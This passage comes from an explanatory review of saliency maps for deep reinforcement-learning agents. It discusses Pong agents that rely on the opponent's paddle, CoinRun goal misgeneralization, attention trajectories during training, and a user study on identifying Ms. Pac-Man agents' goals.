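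Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection of the maps to form and verify their hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues did form them this way, by watching games and noting behaviours that were "atypical, interesting or popular", but the objection is only partly true of the verification. The Amidar experiments averaged the saliency in fixed boxes around the objects and calculated correlations, so other researchers could repeat them without judging pictures by eye. Still, three chosen hypotheses can't show how often such claims fail. Huber and colleagues' own benchmark covers thousands of states and needs no chosen hypotheses, but it scores the network's outputs in fixed states, so it can't test a claim about a strategy.

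Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. Their approach needs a game that the experimenter can alter, and they warn that repeated changes wouldn't work well with recurrent agents.

### A Pong agent that depended on its opponent

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a change to Pong exposed a dependence that had not been clear from saliency maps. The paper introduces SCoBots, agents that make decisions in steps people can read. A SCoBot takes a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree showed that a SCoBot chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

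This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

They then checked whether ordinary deep networks had learned the same shortcut. They hid the opponent, which continued to play as before, and ran the trained agents without any further training. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the table gives the average score in the original game:

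| Agent | Original game | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained with an algorithm called PPO | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with access to all the objects | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot trained without access to the opponent | 17.5 | Could still play |

Random play scores −20.7 in the original game, and the human reference score is 14.6. Ordinary networks trained with DQN, the Q-value method from earlier sections, failed similarly. The last row is a control. It shows that an agent can play well without seeing the opponent, so the other agents failed because of what they had learned, not because the altered game was too hard.

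Saliency maps for the ordinary networks had marked both paddles and the ball, as most people would expect of a good player. Delfosse and colleagues say their results call into question how faithful and how detailed such maps are. The experiment supports the criticism about detail better than the one about faithfulness. The agents did depend on the opponent, so marking it was correct. It is unclear whether marking the ball was wrong, since testing this would require hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible.

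All the marks could be correct. Suppose the agent aims its paddle at 95% of the opponent's height plus 5% of the ball's. If both are at 100 pixels, the target is 100. If hiding an object makes the network treat its height as 0, hiding the opponent moves the target to 5 and the agent misses the ball. Hiding the ball moves the target to 95, which is close enough for a 16-pixel paddle to hit it. Both objects affect the target, so an accurate map marks both. An exact attribution would give the opponent 19 times as much weight as the ball, but even that wouldn't show that the opponent matters because its position stands in for the ball's.

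A screen without an opponent is also out-of-distribution, which could have caused some of the failure. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which breaks the link between the opponent and the ball. They cite the results from both versions as reasons to doubt the maps.

Greydanus and colleagues had also concluded that their Pong agent depended too much on one opponent, but from nearly the opposite evidence. Their maps barely marked the opponent, which they took to mean that the agent had memorised moves that beat it. Both conclusions could be true, since the agents in the two studies had different networks and training. But if the same conclusion can be drawn whether or not a map marks the opponent, the map alone is weak evidence for it.

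### Coins at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent heading for the coin behaves the same as one heading for the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin after training. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agents avoided the coin and headed for the end of the level.

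In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied CoinRun by changing the network instead of the game. They used attributions to identify which internal features detected which objects, then edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards. If they had identified the features correctly, the edited agent should have failed more often because of those hazards and otherwise behaved much the same. They checked this by recording which hazards caused the failures.

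The two experiments test different claims. Editing the weights can show that the agent uses a feature to avoid a hazard, but not whether it is heading for the coin or the end of the level when both are in the same place. Moving the coin separates these goals but doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible for the agent's behavior. A saliency map that marked the coin during ordinary play would fit either goal, because an agent heading for the end of the level could use the coin as a landmark.

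### Following saliency through training

Most of these studies interpret a few frames from a trained agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured how saliency shifts between objects during training and tested experimentally whether the results matched the agents' behaviour. They call an object's share of the saliency "attention", although their networks have no attention layers.

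The measure uses layer-wise relevance propagation in two stages. The first calculates how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributed to the output, and the second calculates how much each object contributed to each neuron. To score an object, the measure multiplies the two contributions for each neuron, adds the products, and averages the totals over 50 inputs. Suppose that, for one input, two neurons account for 0.7 and 0.3 of the output, and the ball accounts for 0.5 of the first neuron and 0.1 of the second. The ball's score for that input is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in the score comes from the network.

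The Breakout experiment compared four training algorithms, with ten agents for each. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn from a store of past experience, while PPO and A2C learn from recent play. With all four, saliency moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before the agents' results improved much. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for PPO and A2C.

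If these shares reflect what the agents use, changing the bricks should do more harm to DQN and QR-DQN. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

A fall from 400 points to 20 gives a Δr of −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, while for PPO and A2C it stayed close to 0. As a control, recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN reached about the same final score as PPO and A2C in the original game, so that score would not have revealed its weakness.

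This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the researchers predicted the agents' behaviour and included a control that could have failed. Changing the colour shows that the network depended on how the bricks looked, but not what it used them for. It could have been planning tunnels or recognising familiar layouts.

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the stored experience was responsible, because it lets an algorithm learn from the same rare events many times. They trained agents that stored between 100 and a million past steps. Larger stores raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller stores handled recoloured bricks better. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each result is an average of only three agents.

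They also built two versions of Pong with a second ball. In the first, the second ball earned nothing. In the second, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. After training, the first ball had the larger share of saliency in the first version, and the second ball had the larger share in the second version. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls, and the agents mostly chose the ball with the larger share. Training agents with the balls' colours swapped didn't change the overall pattern of saliency, so colour alone can't explain it.

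These games contain the same shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the first ball, so an agent could track that ball by watching the opponent. The trials show which ball an agent goes for, but not how it locates the ball. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that a score for each object can obscure relations such as distances, which the SCoBots' decision trees make visible.

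Their third study used a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The agents' saliency was mostly on signals from the arm rather than the camera image. The buttons never moved, so an agent could learn where to reach without looking at them. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, the buttons' share of saliency rose significantly. They see this as evidence that the original agents had overfitted to the arm's signals.

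But the new agents had barely learned the task, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the originals, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test. If they had kept reaching for the old positions, that would have shown they weren't using the image to find the buttons.

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main comparisons using gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, and found similar overall patterns. In the Pong experiments, however, these three methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. The shares compare only the chosen objects, so an object can have a dominant share even if most of the saliency lies elsewhere.

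### Can people identify an agent's goal from a map?

People often use maps to guess what an agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents whose goals they knew. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

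One hundred people saw game situations, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
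| Summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% |

With 400 answers, guessing would usually give between 21% and 29%, so neither the saliency map nor the description of the next action did clearly better than chance. The reward summary's lead came mainly from the agent that was trying to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, and people identified it 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, the summary did little better than guessing.

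When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer for every goal was wrong. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of the 100 answers were that it was trying to eat dots. People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only about 24% of those were right.

The study doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. SARFA is designed to explain a single action, and agents with different goals may take the same action for the same immediate reason. An agent whose goal is to survive and one whose goal is to eat dots should both turn away from a ghost, and accurate maps of the two decisions could look identical. The video had an advantage because it showed a series of actions, which is closer to what participants were asked about. Towers and colleagues also report that some participants found the survey or the explanations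 confusing, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

Greydanus and colleagues had more success in an earlier survey of 31 students, which used the Breakout agents trained with and without useful hint pixels. After watching videos of both agents, 35.5% of the students thought the one without useful hints had the more robust strategy, and 58.1% thought so after watching the same videos with saliency maps. The students always saw the maps second, so some of the change could have come from watching the agents again. But their task was also much easier. The hint pixels had no other role in the game, so seeing that an agent relied on them was enough to explain its strategy. In Ms. Pac-Man, a bright patch over a ghost doesn't show whether the ghost matters as a danger, a source of points or a quick way to lose a life.
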